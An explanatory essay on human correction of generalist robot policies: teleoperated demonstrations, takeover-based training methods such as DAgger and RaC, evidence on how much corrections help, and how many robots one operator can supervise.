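# Whether human correction can scale to generalist robot policies

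## Generalist robot policies, human corrections and the dispute about them

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses, mostly camera images and the positions of its joints, into its next movements. For decades engineers wrote these programs by hand, one for each task. A generalist robot policy is a single neural network that learns many tasks and often runs on several kinds of robot, unlike a specialist policy, which does one task. Many generalist policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "fold the shirt", into motor commands.

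Generalist robot policies now do paid work in laundromats and warehouses, but they still fail often enough that the companies running them keep people on call. When a robot gets stuck, a remote operator looks through its cameras, steers it past the problem and gives control back. The recording of those few seconds may then be used to train the next version of the policy. People in the field disagree about how long this arrangement will last. Some see it as a step toward robots that need no human help, others as a bottleneck to remove quickly, and at least one observer thinks it will be the real business for years to come.

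### Learning from demonstrations

Engineers build a VLA on top of a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web text and images to answer questions about pictures. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, explained the company's design in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. The company took an open model from Google and added a second module, the "action expert". When told to clean up a kitchen, the model can first write out an intermediate step, such as picking up a dish, and the action expert then generates the movement. The company uses a separate module for this because text is a poor format for continuous movements that need many commands a second.

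Web data teaches the policy what objects such as cups look like and roughly where they are in an image. But Physical Intelligence's researchers explain in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that the internet offers them no free data on robot actions, so they have to create their own. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly, nearby or from a distance. A demonstration is a recording of a whole task performed this way, including video and every joint position. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, compares teleoperation to puppeteering, which takes skill and patience.

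Training then has two stages. In pretraining, the network trains on a large, mixed collection of demonstrations. Erdem Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* gives the example of Octo, an early generalist policy trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. In fine-tuning, engineers adapt the network to a particular task. Bıyık says the standard practice is to use hundreds of good teleoperated demonstrations for each new task. The basic method is imitation, in which the network receives the images and instruction from one moment of a recording, and the training procedure adjusts it until its output matches the movement the person made next.

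Imitation works in situations where the recordings contain many examples and gives little guidance elsewhere. A person who folds shirts well seldom drops a sleeve, so the recordings contain few examples of it. The policy will eventually drop one because it only approximates the person's movements. The camera image then differs slightly from anything in the training data, so the policy's next movement is slightly worse, and the image after that differs more.

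Slips do much more damage when a policy cannot recover from them. As a simple model, suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of putting it in an unfamiliar situation. If the policy can never return to familiar ones, then in a task of 1,000 decisions (100 seconds) it makes about 50 of them, on average, in unfamiliar situations. In a task twice as long, it makes nearly 190. If it recovers by its next decision, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2. When slips are rare, the number of decisions made in unfamiliar situations therefore grows roughly with the square of the task's length if the policy cannot recover, and in proportion to the length if it can. Real policies fall somewhere between these extremes, but a robot folding a whole basket of laundry makes a great many decisions in which it could slip.

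Some ability to recover comes from broad training alone. Levine told Patel about a laundry robot that picked up two T-shirts by accident, started folding one, and threw the other back in the bin when it got in the way. It did the same whenever the researchers dropped something extra on the table. Nobody had set out to collect data for that. Levine explained that a model with enough varied behavior in its training data starts to recombine those behaviors. The more recoveries a policy learns from broad training, the fewer a person has to demonstrate.

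### A missed grasp and what follows it

Weave Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, has laundry-folding robots working in Bay Area businesses and sells a stationary home version, the Isaac 0. Cloth is hard for a robot to handle because it deforms, garments differ in size and fabric, and one slightly misplaced corner can affect the final fold.

During an autonomous rollout, an attempt at the task with no person in control, a robot reaching for a twisted pair of trousers in the heap may close its gripper on nothing, open it, and close it on nothing again. Physical Intelligence (2026), whose models Weave uses, counts two or more such misses in a row as one missed grasp sequence. The robot may well keep missing, because a policy with a short memory has little information showing that it has just tried the same thing twice. The model that Levine and Patel discussed used about one second of past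 images.

When a garment is in a pose that the robot cannot recover from, a Weave specialist takes over remotely, according to the investor-research site Sacra. This is an intervention. The specialist receives the head and wrist camera feeds and diagnostic information, but no sound, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. The specialist fixes the garment with five to ten seconds of remote control and then hands the work back to the robot, according to eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. Weave calls this a correction. In the rest of this discussion, an intervention counts as a correction only if its recorded actions are used to train the policy.

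The last step is retraining. Physical Intelligence added data from Weave's robots to the pretraining of its model π0.6 and compared the result with the same model trained without that data. Missed grasp sequences fell by 42% and interventions per load by half, though remote specialists still step in. The company does not separate the corrections in that data from the demonstrations and ordinary operation, so the gain can be attributed only to the data as a whole.

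A claim that a robot needs help "less often" needs a unit, because interventions can be counted per hour of work, per task or per load, and these rates can change differently. New Atlas reports that the Isaac 0 takes 30 to 90 minutes per load. Six interventions per load would mean twelve an hour at the fastest speed and four an hour at the slowest, so a slow robot looks better by the hour while needing just as much help with each load. An autonomy rate measures the share of working time, or of jobs, that the robot completes without a person in control. Twenty fixes of five seconds each can give the same autonomy rate as one long intervention but make very different demands on the person helping.

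### Teaching, rescue and safety supervision

A person who can take control of a robot does up to three jobs, and much of the argument about whether people will stay in that role comes from treating those jobs as one.

Teaching uses interventions to improve the policy, while rescue uses them to finish the current job. Weave, for example, promises rescue for its newer home robot, the Isaac 1. The company's FAQ, quoted by Manton Reece (2026), offers teleoperation "when needed to guarantee we complete tasks". Safety supervision is the standing ability to watch the robot and stop it, whether or not anyone ever has to.

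One takeover can do several of these jobs at once. Ultra, a company whose robots pack e-commerce orders, told Physical Intelligence that its remote team steps in to keep orders correct and in doing so generates data for the next model. But the jobs can also be done separately. Rescuing a robot from the same jammed bag for the hundredth time adds little useful training data, and an engineer can collect corrections without a customer by staging the failure in a laboratory. An emergency stop protects people and property but provides little training information, because it shows what the robot should not have done but not what it should have done instead. Bıyık criticizes earlier training methods because they often treated every intervention as the same penalty and lost the information in how the person corrected the robot.

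Rodney Brooks, who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, gives two examples that don't involve VLA models. He writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo's driverless taxis depend on three separate crews: agents whom passengers can call, staff who send the cars instructions (to ignore a dead traffic light, for example), and gig workers who go out to shut a door that someone left open. The staff who send instructions rescue cars without teleoperating them. Brooks's current company, Robust AI, runs mobile robots in warehouses and factories with no remote operators to rescue them, but anyone on the floor can take hold of a robot and redirect it. This keeps a form of safety supervision at almost no cost, because the people who provide it are there anyway.

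How much supervision a robot needs also depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. Levine compares a learner driver, whom nobody would leave alone in a car, with a child washing dishes, whom most parents would leave alone. Dropping a plate is a minor mistake, and the robot can try again with the next one. This argument applies to much household work, but much less to tasks such as lifting a frail person out of bed.

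So whether human help is temporary may depend on the job the human does. Teaching by correction could end once other kinds of data work just as well. Rescue could end when the remaining failures cost less than the staff who fix them, or when customers refuse to let strangers watch. Reece holds that a home robot is not ready to sell until it can work autonomously and in private. Safety supervision ends only when customers, insurers or regulators accept robots working without it, which may be long after a supervisor last had to intervene.

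### Who expects what

Levine expects companies to release robots gradually, with people playing a large but temporary part, and says that for now "robot plus human is much better than just human or just robot." Levine compares this to coding assistants, which began by completing lines, went on to write larger pieces of code, and got more freedom as they improved. A robot might first make the coffee and later run the coffee shop. In Levine's view, people speed this up because a person working beside a robot wants the job to succeed and can see when it goes wrong. A badly folded shirt is obvious in a way that a chatbot's wrong answer may not be. Helping the robot can also come to take less effort. While working on the model π0.5, Levine's team found that once the policy was good enough, it could learn from being told what to do in words ("pick up the cup").

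When Patel pressed for a date by which a robot could run a house entirely on its own, Levine gave a median estimate of five years, or about 2030. Levine said the estimate assumed some luck and a plan that works, and declined to guess what share of physical labor robots would be doing by then. Patel objected that self-driving cars took more than a decade to reach wide deployment after Google began its project in 2009. Levine replied that machine perception was poor in 2009, that language models now supply a good deal of common sense, and that a household robot, unlike a car, can make small mistakes and learn from them. The last point is the strongest, but it better explains how soon robots could start working in homes than how soon they could run a house alone.

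1X and Dyna Robotics say that relying on human operators limits robot learning. According to The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026), 1X, which makes the home humanoid NEO, says that the speed at which human operators can collect data has held humanoids back, and that its new World Model lets NEO collect its own. Dyna Robotics (2026), announcing a model pretrained on video of people, quotes its co-founder Jason Ma as saying that manual teleoperation "simply cannot scale to general intelligence".

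Jim Fan, who directs AI research at NVIDIA, dated the golden era of teleoperation to 2022–2025 in a Paris talk covered by humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026). Fan said a robot can collect teleoperation data for at most 24 hours a day, and in practice for about three. Fan would replace most of this data with simulation and video from cameras that people wear while they work, but an example Fan gave still includes four hours of teleoperation. Fan is more cautious about homes than Levine is. Radical Ventures' *Jim Fan on The Future of Robotics and Embodied AI* reports that Fan expects the first breakthroughs in factories and automated laboratories, with homes a longer-term challenge.

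All three complaints are about training data and leave open who helps the robot when it fails at a customer's site. 1X's own product illustrates the gap. The company launched its World Model in January 2026, but in October the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still described NEO, by then on sale for $20,000, as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

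Steve Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, an opinion piece for The Robot Report, argues that 1X should embrace teleoperation. Crowe had yet to see any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. Laundry alone means emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting away. Crowe recommends selling NEO as a body for remote workers, who could clean homes and hotels or help in eldercare from miles away, and using the subscription income to pay for the slow development of autonomy. Crowe calls teleoperation "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline" and places reliable autonomy in the distant future. The proposal's weakness is that a service with one operator for each robot saves no working hours. It only lets the work be done remotely, and the value of that has to cover the machine's price.

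Goldberg agrees with the companies that data is scarce but disagrees about the remedy. By Goldberg's estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material that trained current vision-language models, while the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data. At Fan's three hours a day, 800,000 robots, each with an operator, would need a full year to close the gap. Levine doubts that this is the right target, since nobody knows how much data robots need, and prefers to ask how much would get them started on useful work that yields more.

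Goldberg's view on that last point is close to Levine's. Goldberg wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, deploy robots on narrow jobs, have people help when the robots fail, and use the resulting data to expand into similar jobs. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting packages, with people handling the few dropped each hour. That is far more than the teleoperated dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but it covers many kinds of packages and little variety in tasks, which a general-purpose robot also needs. Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will come eventually but gives no date.

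Brooks is the most skeptical. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks writes that the key metric for self-driving cars will be the human intervention rate, because it determines whether the service makes money. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployable humanoid robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Brooks also expects no product before 2030 that can even navigate nearly any American home, and in mid-2026 thought it might take longer than that.

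The disagreement with Levine is real but narrower than the dates suggest. Levine's robots fold laundry with simple two-fingered grippers, so a household robot might manage without good hands. If it cannot, the hardware is the limit, and neither more corrections nor more video will remove it.

Nearly everyone quoted here has a stake in the outcome. Levine, Ma, Goldberg and Brooks helped found robot companies, and Fan works for a firm that sells the computing that such models run on.

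### What would tell the positions apart

The most direct evidence is the number of interventions per robot-hour on a named task, tracked over successive versions of the policy. Levine, Goldberg and the companies all expect this rate to fall but disagree about the cause, so a fall alone would settle little. If 1X, Dyna and Fan are right, the rate should keep falling after a company stops collecting teleoperated data. If corrections provide information that video and simulation lack, the decline should slow at that point. Brooks's argument suggests a third outcome, in which the rate drops and then levels off above zero wherever the surroundings are open and messy.

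The intervention rate has to be reported with the number of staff per robot, because it doesn't count people who are paid to be available. A robot that needs one ten-second fix an hour still takes up a full-time worker if someone must watch its cameras constantly. The staff count should include everyone the service needs, even the person who shuts the taxi door. The inverse of staff per robot, the number of robots one person can supervise at once, is called the fan-out. Crowe's plan implies a fan-out of about one in homes for years, while Levine's implies one that rises steadily. A fully autonomous housekeeper would remove the limit on fan-out.

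Both numbers then have to stay good as robots take on more tasks, and a fleet-wide average is a misleading way to check this. Suppose a fleet folds only shirts and improves from two interventions an hour to one. The company then adds trousers, which need nine an hour, for half of the working time. The fleet's average rises to five, more than double where it began, although the policy got better at folding shirts. A company could also lower its average without improving the policy, by quietly dropping its hardest garments. The most useful figures would be the intervention rate in the first week of each new task and the hours of human demonstration and correction spent preparing for it. If both shrink from one new task to the next, the general policy is taking over work that people used to do. If neither shrinks, the need for correctors grows with the number of tasks.

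## What a correction teaches and how far the lesson carries

A correction shows a policy what to do in a situation its own actions led to, and demonstrations contain few such situations. Corrections can therefore fix failures that more demonstrations would not, and several experiments support this. There is much less evidence that corrections on one task improve performance on another, and the amount of human work a generalist policy needs depends heavily on whether they do.

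### Why the policy's own mistakes make good training data

When a robot keeps missing a pair of trousers and closing its gripper on nothing, a person who takes over records the image the policy received and a movement that solves the problem. After retraining, the policy is more likely to make that movement when it misses again. The person's effort also goes where the policy needs help, because nobody takes over during the parts that already work.

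*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) puts the difference in mathematical form. It treats a task as T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy trained only on demonstrations picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the expert would reach. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most Tε, so its expected extra cost over T steps, compared with the expert, is at most εT². This is the same quadratic growth as in the earlier example of a policy that cannot recover. Some problems do produce this growth, so a better proof could not remove it.

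With corrective labels, ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, so the policy makes about Tε mistakes in the whole task. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert handles everything after it, the extra cost is at most uTε.

Corrective labels help most when the expert can undo mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit for plain imitation is 0.001 × 100² = 10, a tenth of the task's maximum possible loss. With corrective labels, the limit is 0.1u. If the expert could recover from any mistake by losing two steps, u would be 2 and the limit would be 0.2, one-fiftieth of the limit for plain imitation. If one mistake could ruin the rest of the task, u would be close to 100 and the limit would again be about 10.

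The result assumes that an expert knows a good corrective action for every situation the policy reaches, and that the situation can still be fixed. Crumpled cloth nearly always can be, but a dropped glass can't, so a person has to foresee the mistake and step in before the glass falls. The example also slightly favors corrections by using the same ε with and without them. A policy gets into more varied situations than an expert does, so reaching an error rate of 0.001 in them may take more training. Both figures are upper limits, and a policy that has learned from broad training how to recover from some mistakes, like the laundry robot that threw the spare T-shirt back in the bin, will do better than εT².

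Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations and run it, and an expert then labels every situation it reached with the right action. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, train again and repeat. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, with a person supplying the steering, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

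The cycle has to repeat because each new policy makes different mistakes. Ross and colleagues note that the first few policies may reach situations that no longer matter once the policy improves. Some corrections therefore go out of date, and a company that changes its model may need new ones.

### From labels to takeovers

DAgger is awkward for human experts. While the policy moves the arm, the person has to indicate many times a second what they would do instead, without seeing any effect of their choices. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger (Michael Kelly and colleagues, 2019), adapted the method to people. The person takes over when the policy gets into trouble, as Weave's specialists do, and only the actions taken during the takeover become new training labels. Most corrections today take this basic form.

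A takeover also contains information about the moments before it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, used this in a system called Sirius. In training, Sirius gives extra weight to the person's actions, which take a person's time to collect and come from situations the policy could not handle. It gives less weight to the robot's actions just before the takeover, on the assumption that the person stepped in because those actions were going wrong. Sirius improved success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and 27% on two real-robot tasks.

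Liu and colleagues also found that they could discard 85% of the stored data and do as well or better. Hours of smooth operation mostly repeat what the policy already does. A company's claim to have logged many robot hours is therefore weak evidence of how much its robots will learn from them.

By 2026 the approach had become standard for laundry. According to *ClothDojo* (2026), recent VLAs that pick up, flatten, fold and stack garments are first trained on human demonstrations, then run on their own to show where they fail, and then trained on human corrections in the situations they reached.

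### How much corrections add

The fairest comparison trains two copies of the same policy on equal amounts of new data, using demonstrations for one and takeovers for the other. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on four two-armed tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a metal chain into a box. They tested each policy 20 times per task without human help. The policies trained on sessions with takeovers got further through all four tasks than the policy trained on extra demonstrations.

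In the screwdriver task, the operator controlled the robot for only about 48 seconds, or 3.69% of the 21.6 minutes of robot activity recorded in the training session. However, the operator had to watch the whole session and confirm each success.

Those 48 seconds do not seem to account for the whole gain. When Gu and colleagues trained only on the human-controlled parts of the new data, the policy completed 67.5% of the task's milestones, compared with 80% when it also learned from its own actions in successful attempts. Each attempt has two milestones, so the scores were 27 and 32 out of 40, and chance could explain part of the gap. If the gap holds up, a takeover also helps by rescuing an attempt that would otherwise have failed, which makes the rest of that attempt usable as training data.

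Hu and colleagues studied what a person should do during a takeover. Operators using HG-DAgger mostly push the task forward from wherever the robot went wrong. In RaC, the operator first moves the robot back to a position that was common in the original demonstrations, then completes the current step. The attempt ends when the takeover does, because anything afterward would start from a situation the person had helped create.

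The robot moves back first because retreating is easier to learn than repairing. A hanger can be almost anywhere above a shirt before the robot tries to insert it, but it has to end up inside the collar. A policy that has learned to back out can also try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and failures do no damage, the robot will succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time. Ordinary data contains few recoveries. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used public dataset, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes.

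Hu and colleagues tested RaC on one simulated assembly task and three real tasks. The real tasks were taking a hanger from a rack, working it into both sides of a shirt collar and hanging the shirt up; sealing an airtight container by snapping down four tabs; and packing a burger into a takeout box. These took six, ten and nine rounds of takeovers and retraining respectively. RaC consistently did better than HG-DAgger. On shirt hanging, it succeeded in 78.3% of 60 attempts after five hours of data. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier project, had reached 75% on a very similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours of data.

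RaC does save human time, but probably less than the drop from 89 hours to 5 suggests. The earlier project used different robots, and 60 attempts leave a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the two success rates are indistinguishable. Hu and colleagues also compared RaC with collecting more full demonstrations on their own robot, for shirt hanging only, and found RaC at least twice as data-efficient. The five hours cover demonstrations, recoveries and corrections, but not the time someone spent watching attempts that needed no help.

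RaC's second rule, ending the attempt after each human takeover, gives cleaner training data but suits a laboratory better than a business, whose customers need the task finished. In a simulated comparison, letting the policy continue after a takeover made the data less useful. A company whose remote staff take over from robots mid-job and then let them continue may therefore learn less from each takeover than the laboratory results suggest.

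In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale. They trained XR-2, a generalist VLA policy with five billion parameters, on household data sponsored in part by the company PrimeBot. Its success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of expert demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, then levelled off, at 82% with 160 hours.

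In a separate experiment, operators corrected a version of the policy that had learned ten sub-tasks. They took over when it failed, fixed or finished the sub-task, and handed control back without restarting. Over three rounds, success at folding rose from 58% to 74%, 82% and then 93%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the failures remaining after 120 hours come from situations that experts never reach, so only corrections can fix them. That explanation fits the theory, but their experiments do not quite establish it. The corrected policy started at 58%, well below the level where demonstrations had stopped helping, so more demonstrations might have produced much of the same gain. Only the last round, from 82% to 93%, went beyond what demonstrations had achieved in the other experiment. They also report success by round, not by hours of human work. A cleaner test would have started from the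 policy at 82% and given one copy 40 hours of corrections and another 40 hours of demonstrations.

In their survey of robot training data, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly read the folding results as support for collecting targeted corrections "rather than an unrestricted scaling claim". The same results show how much demonstrations contribute early on, since 90 more hours of ordinary demonstrations produced most of XR-2's improvement. A policy that succeeds a third of the time fails in so many ways that correcting each of them would be slow.

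### Fixing a failure without losing other skills

Retraining on corrections can damage skills the policy already had. Xu and colleagues guard against this by mixing corrections with an equal number of expert recordings and by giving every sub-task at least 5% of the corrections. With ten sub-tasks, these minimums take up half of the corrections, and the rest go mainly to the sub-tasks that fail most. If folding succeeded 58% of the time and the other nine sub-tasks 95%, folding would get about 22% of the corrections. Part of the human effort therefore goes to sub-tasks that already work, and the number of those grows with every skill the policy learns.

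In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by leaving the original network unchanged. They observe that many failures are near misses, in which the gripper arrives almost where it should. To correct one, a person holds a button on a virtual-reality controller and nudges the robot, and the system adds this small offset to the movement the policy had already chosen. The offset fades out when the person lets go. Training then adjusts only a small add-on network with about 10,000 parameters, which learns to match the person's movement at the corrected moments and the original policy's movement everywhere else. A few recordings of successful attempts help preserve the rest of the behavior.

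On picking and placing, pouring, setting a cup upright and insertion, the corrected policies succeeded in 80% of the cases that had previously failed, and still handled the cases that had worked before. The method needs few corrections and avoids full retraining. But a nudge cannot repair a plan that is wrong from the start, and Welte and colleagues deliberately limit each lesson to situations close to the failure. A robot that needed a nudge with one cup may need another with a cup of a different shape. Limiting the lessons this way protects existing skills, but it leaves a lot of correcting to do for a company with thousands of robots in different homes.

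### Teaching the reason for a correction

A person who takes over to stop a robot from hitting a coffee machine with a mug usually has a general rule in mind, such as keeping the mug clear of the machine. Ordinary training on the takeover uses only the camera images and the arm's movements. If the machine stands somewhere else the next day, the recorded movement may be wrong even though the rule still holds.

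In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the rule behind a correction. The operator takes over and describes the correction in a sentence. A vision-language model then locates the objects involved and proposes a small program with two main parts. One specifies when the rule applies, such as while the robot is placing the mug, and the other penalizes violations of the rule, such as moving too close to the machine.

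The system checks each proposal against the recordings. The penalty has to be higher just before the person took over than during the correction, and the rule has to trigger at least once before the takeover. If a proposal fails, the model revises it. When the robot later works on its own, the VLA, which never changes, suggests several possible movements. The system predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot makes the one with the lowest penalty.

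Bahety and colleagues compared inferring rules from corrections with fine-tuning the same VLA on the same five to eight corrections per task. In simulated kitchens, fine-tuning improved success by 40% when the robot started from the position where the person had corrected it, but not when the objects moved or the kitchen changed. The inferred rules helped in all three conditions. On a task with a coffee mug, the rules reached 84% success after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached only 28% with at least as many. On three real tasks, the robot with inferred rules completed 61.0% of the stages on average, against 35.1% for the next-best method.

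A further test used one correction about avoiding a coffee machine's steam handle. The researchers steered the robot toward the handle in ten new scenes, and the resulting rule prevented a collision every time.

Some of this advantage comes from the test conditions. In simulation, the system predicted the effects of each movement with the simulator's own physics, so its predictions were probably more accurate than they would be on any real robot. On the real robots it had to use a simpler model, and its lead over the uncorrected policy was not statistically clear when objects were in new positions in a familiar scene. Eight corrections are very few for fine-tuning a large network, so the 28% is weak evidence of what a company with thousands of corrections could achieve. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover spatial relations but not contact forces, which matter when a robot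 presses a lid shut. The rules only choose among movements that the VLA suggests, so they cannot help if none of those would work.

### From one task to another

None of these studies measures whether corrections on one task help a generalist policy with a different one. Hu and colleagues tested each task separately and left generalist models to future work. Gu and colleagues adapted their model to one task at a time and did not test how long it kept what it had learned. Xu and colleagues had a policy suitable for such a test, with corrections spread among its ten sub-tasks, but they report the effect only on folding. Bahety and colleagues mention related tasks in their abstract, but their reported experiments change objects' positions and surroundings within a task. Physical Intelligence found that data from Weave's robots halved interventions per load, but this was on the same laundry work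 that supplied the data.

There is reason to expect some of what a correction teaches to transfer to other tasks. Opening the gripper, backing away and trying again is useful in almost every task, but recoveries are rare in the recordings that generalist policies learn from. Ye and colleagues observe that most robot datasets favor successful demonstrations and collectors often discard failures. A few thousand corrections could therefore teach a general habit that the original training barely covered.

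The evidence against corrections carrying over to new objects is indirect but worth taking seriously. If a few corrections don't help a robot handle the same mug in a new position, they are unlikely to help it handle a screwdriver. Larger numbers of corrections may generalize better, as happened with demonstrations, where broad and varied data produced abilities that nobody had set out to teach.

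Engineers could settle much of this with an experiment. They would start with a generalist policy that folds shirts, folds trousers and packs boxes, and collect corrections only on shirt folding. They would train one copy of the policy on those corrections and another on the same number of hours of new shirt-folding demonstrations. Testing both copies on all three tasks would show whether the corrections improved trouser folding and whether they improved or worsened box packing. Repeating the test with ten times as many corrections would show whether transfer appears only at scale.

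How far corrections transfer matters less for the number of tasks than for the variety within them. If nothing transferred and every task needed RaC's five hours, a thousand tasks would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's full-time work, which a robot company could easily afford. But those five hours produced a 78% success rate with only five child-size polo shirts and one kind of hanger. If each task needed fresh corrections for a hundred combinations of objects and rooms, the total would be 500,000 hours, or 250 years. Inferring reasons, as Bahety and colleagues do, is meant to reduce the hours this variety requires.

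Neither total includes the time people spend watching robots that turn out not to need help. In Gu and colleagues' screwdriver session, the operator spent about 27 times as long watching the robot as controlling it. Unless a robot can reliably signal that it needs help, or one person can watch many robots at once, most of the time a person spends on a correction goes to waiting for the mistake.

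## How many robots and tasks one person can supervise

The cost of supervision depends largely on how many robots one operator can supervise. That number can largely be worked out with arithmetic, but the simplest calculation overestimates it.

### Fan-out and its ceiling

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived the fan-out, or robots per person, from two quantities, and later researchers write their formula as

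fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. If each robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, a person can help nine other robots in turn while the first works alone, so the fan-out, or number of robots one person can supervise, is ten.

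Fan-out also equals 1 divided by the share of time each robot needs a person. According to Physical Intelligence, Ultra's packing robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If each robot needed a person for the remaining 3.6% of the time, the fan-out would be 1/0.036, or about 28.

That figure drops quickly once it includes the time an operator needs to understand the problem. Suppose each intervention takes ten seconds, about as long as Weave's longer garment fixes. If interventions take up 3.6% of the time, the robot works alone for about 268 seconds between them. If the operator also needs 20 seconds to check the cameras and work out what went wrong, the interaction time is 30 seconds and the fan-out is 268/30 + 1, or about 10, even though the share of time a person spends in control would hardly change.

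*Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood that ran tests on simulated search robots, divides interaction time into four parts: monitoring the robots and choosing one, getting reacquainted with that robot's situation, solving its problem and giving the command. Monitoring takes longer with more robots, and getting reacquainted takes longer when the situations vary more. A generalist policy makes getting reacquainted harder, because an operator who moves from a jammed parcel to a half-folded shirt to a stuck dishwasher door has more to work out than one who sees only shirts.

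A better policy raises fan-out only if operators trust it enough to leave it alone. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing simulated robots at random spots and timing how long they kept making progress. These times were consistently longer than users actually left the robots alone, because users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or doubted that it would sort out a small problem.

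### Robots that wait for help

The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. Suppose one person supervises 20 robots, each of which needs help 3.6% of the time, independently of the others. No robot needs help 48% of the time (0.964^20), and exactly one does 36% of the time. The other 16% of the time, two or more need help at once and at least one has to wait.

Even this is too optimistic, because one robot may still be waiting for help when the next one fails. A standard queueing model, in which the times between failures and the lengths of interventions vary randomly, accounts for this. With one operator and 20 robots, at least one robot is waiting about 44% of the time. The average wait is about one and a half times the length of an average intervention, and about 18 of the 20 robots are working at any moment. With 28 robots, more than three would be waiting on average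 and fewer than 24 would be working. Going from 20 to 28 robots would therefore add only about five and a half robots' worth of work.

Robots spend less time waiting for help when a larger team of operators shares them. Two operators who share 40 robots have the same workload as one operator with 20, but the average wait is half as long because one operator is often free while the other is busy. A company with hundreds of operators would lose little robot time to random waiting, unless it had to divide the operators by task or by customer.

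Queues are not the only source of delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with military or pilot training, each supervised four simulated drones with different levels of automation. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for their operator cut the predicted fan-out, or number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%. The cut was smallest for the most automated version, in which the system armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Drones waited mostly because operators did not notice that they needed attention. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in queues.

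Cuts of that size would reduce a fan-out of 28 to between 9 and 18. The drone figures come from only three people at each level of automation and from a different kind of work, so they are a reason for caution but not a reliable forecast. They suggest that making alarms reliable could matter more than making operators faster.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Twenty robots that each need help 3.6% of the time already take up 72% of one person's time.

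### When robots fail together

Robots that run the same policy are unlikely to fail independently. If a supplier changes its packaging or a software update contains a fault, many robots can get stuck on the same problem at once.

Suppose 20 robots each need help 2% of the time in normal conditions, but 5% of the time a shared problem raises this to 34%. Each robot still needs help only 3.6% of the time on average. In normal conditions, one operator is busy only 40% of the time. During the shared problem, the robots need nearly seven operators working full time. A company can either employ seven operators who are idle most of the day, or employ one and let most of the fleet stop when a shared problem occurs.

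Pooling operators across customers helps when one warehouse gets a new kind of bag, but not when a faulty update has reached every robot. Such shared failures take a lot of operator time when they happen, but they may be the easiest to remove permanently, because a correction on one robot can be used to train the policy they all run.

### Deciding which robot gets help

A person who has to watch every robot to know when to step in cannot supervise many. Chen, Zou and colleagues write in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* that methods that use human corrections to speed up reinforcement learning still need one supervisor per robot, and that supervisors tire in long sessions. Several groups have therefore tried to let software decide when a robot needs a person and which robot the person should help first.

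An early study, *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), considers fleets in which every robot runs the same policy and learns from every takeover. Its method gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. The recommended version puts stopped robots that need a physical reset first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, as measured by disagreement among several copies of the network. Robots that a second network predicts are likely to get stuck come last. For an initial period, supervisors ignore the stopped robots and teach the others, since a poor policy would soon get a reset robot stuck again. Supervisors also stay with each robot for a minimum time so that they do not keep switching.

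Hoque and colleagues judged the methods by their return on human effort. For N robots and M supervisors, this is

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping)

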